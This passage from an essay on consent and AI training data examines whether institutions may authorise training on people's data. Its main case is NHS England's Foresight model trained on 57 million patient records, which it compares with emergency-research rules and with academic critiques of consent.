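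But consulting students doesn't give the university the right to consent for them. The proposed council could only advise, so a university that wanted the licence could ignore its advice and sign. In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), Hollanek, Pi and colleagues warn of a similar problem at AI companies, where vague promises to put affected people first can lead to "participation-washing", in which consultation makes a decision look fairer than it is.

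A council with a binding veto would protect students better, but it should not be able to license everyone's work, because current students elect its members and Turnitin's archive also contains essays by people who graduated years ago. The performers' union is a better model because it sets minimum terms and leaves the final decision to each member.

In general, an institution has a reasonable case for authorizing training if:

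- the use serves the purpose for which people provided the data, or a public purpose that someone with proper authority has openly approved;
- the people whose data it uses share in the benefits;
- the institution gets no payment or favour that could distort its judgment;
- anyone who objects can leave the dataset without leaving the institution.

The last condition may look too strict, because public bodies often make binding decisions for people. Nobody in England can opt out of paying tax, and refusing to fill in the census is a crime. If a democratic state can require both for the common good, perhaps its health service can use medical records to improve care without giving each patient a veto.

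### The model trained on England's medical records

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on records of about 57 million people in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered November 2018 to December 2023 and contained over 10 billion events, such as diagnoses, hospital admissions and prescriptions. An earlier version, trialled at two NHS trusts, had shown promise in forecasting patients' disorders and medications (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025).

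This is a much better case for institutional authority than Turnitin's use of student essays. A public health service was trying to improve care for the population whose records it used. The data and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure computer environment. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the records or the model.

NHS England also had a good reason to include as many people as possible, because smaller datasets often contain too few people from minorities or with rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would affect about 570 of the 57 million. If the NHS asked everyone to opt in and one in five agreed, the dataset would include about 114 of those patients. If it used an opt-out and one in twenty opted out, the dataset would include about 541. Both rates are invented, and people with a stigmatised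 illness might opt out more often than others, but an opt-out would usually lose far fewer patients than an opt-in.

**How the project got approval**

For Foresight, NHS England used an existing data sharing agreement with a group of universities and didn't ask Parliament or patients for approval. The agreement dated from the Covid pandemic and was for a programme on Covid and heart disease, led by the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK).

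In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister, Merron (2025), said that every project under the agreement needed approval from the programme's oversight board, including the board's NHS representative. An independent group had reviewed the agreement eight times, and a group that included doctors' representatives had advised on it twice.

Those reviews all took place between 2020 and 2022. Foresight began only in 2023, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator by the campaign group medConfidential. The reviewers had therefore considered the agreement but not the model. Michigan had a similar problem with its volunteers, but here the institution was stretching its own earlier approval to cover a new model.

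**Whether opt-outs applied**

English patients have two main ways to opt out. They can tell their GP practice not to share their records for purposes beyond their own care, or they can register a National Data Opt-Out. medConfidential says the GP opt-out kept a patient's GP records out of the pandemic dataset. The National Data Opt-Out did not apply because pandemic work was exempt from it.

The training data could therefore include the records of a patient who had registered only the national opt-out. It might even include those of a patient who had opted out through her GP, since Foresight also used hospital and vaccination records.

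medConfidential accepts that the exception was legitimate for pandemic work, so much depends on whether Foresight was pandemic work. The researchers' own slides, in *UK AI 2025* (2025), state that the data was available only for research related to Covid. NHS England described the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic, but listed uses beyond Covid among its plans. A model that learns from more than 40,000 kinds of medical event could certainly help with Covid research. It's still hard to see why patients should have lost their national opt-out for a project that began three years after the emergency did.

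**The pause**

The project became widely known in May 2025, when its backers announced it to the press. Leaders of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they hadn't known that the GP data was training an AI model. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, a BMA representative said that "patients shouldn't have to worry" that what they tell their GP will be fed to AI without full safeguards. The College's chair stressed in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that the data had been intended for Covid research.

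The doctors had standing to complain because each GP practice is legally responsible for the records it holds (Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). Their joint committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the regulator. According to the Advisory Group for Data's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 5 June, NHS England agreed to the pause, and its data protection office began a review. NHS England had already told the researchers they could not start new projects under the agreement.

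NHS England sent the final batch of projects awaiting approval to this advisory group. medConfidential reports that the group declined to support most of them. That doesn't show how the group would have judged Foresight, but it suggests that the programme's own board had been less strict.

**Where it stands**

The outcome of the review is unclear. NHS England gave the Advisory Group for Data (2025) a verbal update in a confidential session in August. The regulator withheld part of the information when someone asked for its correspondence with NHS England about the model (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)).

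In August 2026 the researchers published a paper about Foresight, but the project's page still described it as paused, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. The paper contains no results from the secure environment because, before the pause, the team hadn't asked for any to be checked for release (medConfidential, *Health data research in an AI-enabled world*, 2026). medConfidential also says a government direction issued in 2026 lifted the Covid-only limit on the GP data. If so, future researchers may have a firmer legal basis for this kind of work, but patients who relied on the limit have lost it.

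medConfidential is a fierce critic of HDR UK, and some of its accusations go further than its evidence. Yet even its complaint concedes that the project "could have been done safely" through the agreed process. That seems right. A public health service may well be entitled to train a model like Foresight without 57 million signatures. But its authority depends on making the decision openly, and here neither patients nor their doctors' leaders knew about it until the model existed.

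The comparison with tax also doesn't support ignoring opt-outs. A tax system fails if people can leave whenever they like, but Foresight could have worked without data from a modest number of patients. If the NHS invites people to register objections, it should show that the objectors' data makes an important difference to the model before overriding them.

**How far removing names helped**

De-identification lowered the risk to patients but did not eliminate it. NHS England replaced details such as names and dates of birth with a code that linked each patient's records together. medConfidential points out that the dates of a mother's three deliveries are almost certainly unique to her. Someone who knew those dates could find her code and read everything else linked to it.

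The secure environment is the main protection against this, since only approved researchers can work there. According to medConfidential, the team hadn't assessed how to prove that the model contained no personal data. The NHS would need such evidence before releasing the model from the environment.

### What emergency research can teach

American regulators have already had to decide how researchers may proceed when nobody can consent. Suppose a man has a cardiac arrest in the street, and doctors want to test whether a new drug improves his chances. He is unconscious, his family is an hour away, and nobody could have known in advance that he would need the drug.

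The Food and Drug Administration's rule on emergency research, 21 CFR 50.24, allows such trials under strict conditions. The patient's life must be in danger and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. Taking part must offer a prospect of direct benefit to the patient, and the trial must be impracticable without the exception. Before it starts, the researchers must:

- consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come;
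- tell those communities publicly about the plan, its risks and its expected benefits;
- set up an independent committee to monitor the data;
- commit to trying to reach a legal representative in the time available, or failing that a relative who can object.

Afterwards they must tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as they can, and let them withdraw without penalty. They must also publish the results.

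The rule is a useful model because it requires extra safeguards when there is no consent. A public body that wanted to train on medical records could likewise announce the project before training, hold meetings with patients and doctors, appoint independent monitors and publish what it found. Members of the public helped review Foresight, and NHS England cites this as a safeguard. But their review can't replace public notice, because the other patients still didn't know there was anything to object to.

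The comparison with emergency research fails in several ways. The emergency patient can't answer, whereas most of the 57 million patients could have. Getting a reply from each of them would have been impracticable, but the NHS could have told them about the training, since it managed to invite most adults for a Covid vaccine.

The benefits also differ, because the drug might save this man's life today, while Foresight might help a patient one day if it works and reaches her hospital. Some of the people in its data will already have died. Their records may well have been worth using, but the justification has to rest on what other people gain.

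Withdrawal is also much less useful after a model has been trained, so a fair version of the rule for AI would let people object before training starts.

An emergency trial, however, is far more physically dangerous than having one's record included among 57 million, which can't directly injure anyone. This difference supports a lighter version of the rule for medical records, with less elaborate consultation, but it doesn't support secrecy, which did nothing to lower the risk.

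O'Neil notes that even in emergency medicine, researchers sometimes proceed without consent when they could have asked for it, because asking would greatly reduce enrolment or leave some groups underrepresented. The FDA's rule doesn't accept that reason by itself, and companies have even less justification for using it. Turnitin's students were able to answer a request for consent on screen, and using their essays was not going to save their lives.

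### Is consent the wrong tool?

Some critics would say that looking for substitutes still takes consent too seriously. The law professor Daniel Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that most consent to data use is a fiction, because nobody has time to read the notices and few people could judge the risks if they did. He thinks the law should admit this and let such consent authorize very little. A company that relied on it would have duties to ask properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risks.

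Solove's approach would work well if applied to Turnitin. A student's click might let the company check her essay, which she expects, but not use it to develop unrelated products. The click would still give some permission, so the university could keep using the service.

Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum (2014) give two further reasons for doubt in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*. First, a notice short enough to read leaves out important details, while a complete one is too long and complicated. Second, a company can learn from the minority who agree and then draw conclusions about everyone else. If enough volunteers reveal both their purchases and their illnesses, the company can guess a refuser's illness from her purchases alone.

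Patients can agree to treatment without understanding every step because they trust the medical profession's rules. Barocas and Nissenbaum compare consent to data use with this kind of consent. They want to settle the rules for data first and use consent mainly for departures from them.

In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that AI creates a "consent gap" because people can agree to the first use of their data but can't foresee what a model will later produce with it. In their example, a voice actor agrees to let a model use her voice for audiobooks, but the same model could later make her voice endorse a politician. They add that companies that develop a model further often lack the original training data, so they couldn't find the people in it to ask for consent again.

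This is a strong argument against perpetual licences like xAI's, but it doesn't show that consent to training is always meaningless. The voice actor can agree to audiobooks only, and the company can be required to pass that limit on to anyone who uses the model. She can consent to that use without foreseeing every sentence the model will produce.

The critics are right that a signature can't make a bad use acceptable. O'Neil allows that even perfect consent may not cancel some duties, such as the duty to share benefits fairly or not to expose people to serious harm for a trivial reason. Regulators should enforce those duties whether or not people have consented.

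But a system in which experts set the rules and nobody can refuse would have serious drawbacks, because experts can miss things. Colorado's ethics board exempted the secret photographs, and the board overseeing Foresight approved a project that alarmed the doctors responsible for the records. Being able to refuse gives people some protection when the official safeguards fail.

They also have some bargaining power, because a company that needs their agreement has to explain what it wants and perhaps offer something in return. The universities that used Turnitin had that power, but the prisoners whose calls trained the Securus models could refuse only by giving up contact with their families.

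People sometimes object for reasons that no rule about risk would cover. Suppose one of the students photographed in Colorado was a pacifist. The research may never have harmed her, and a careful regulator might have found the privacy risk acceptable. She could still have refused to help soldiers recognise faces. She would then have had no part in building the software, although Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument implies that it could still have worked on her, because it could have learned from everyone else.
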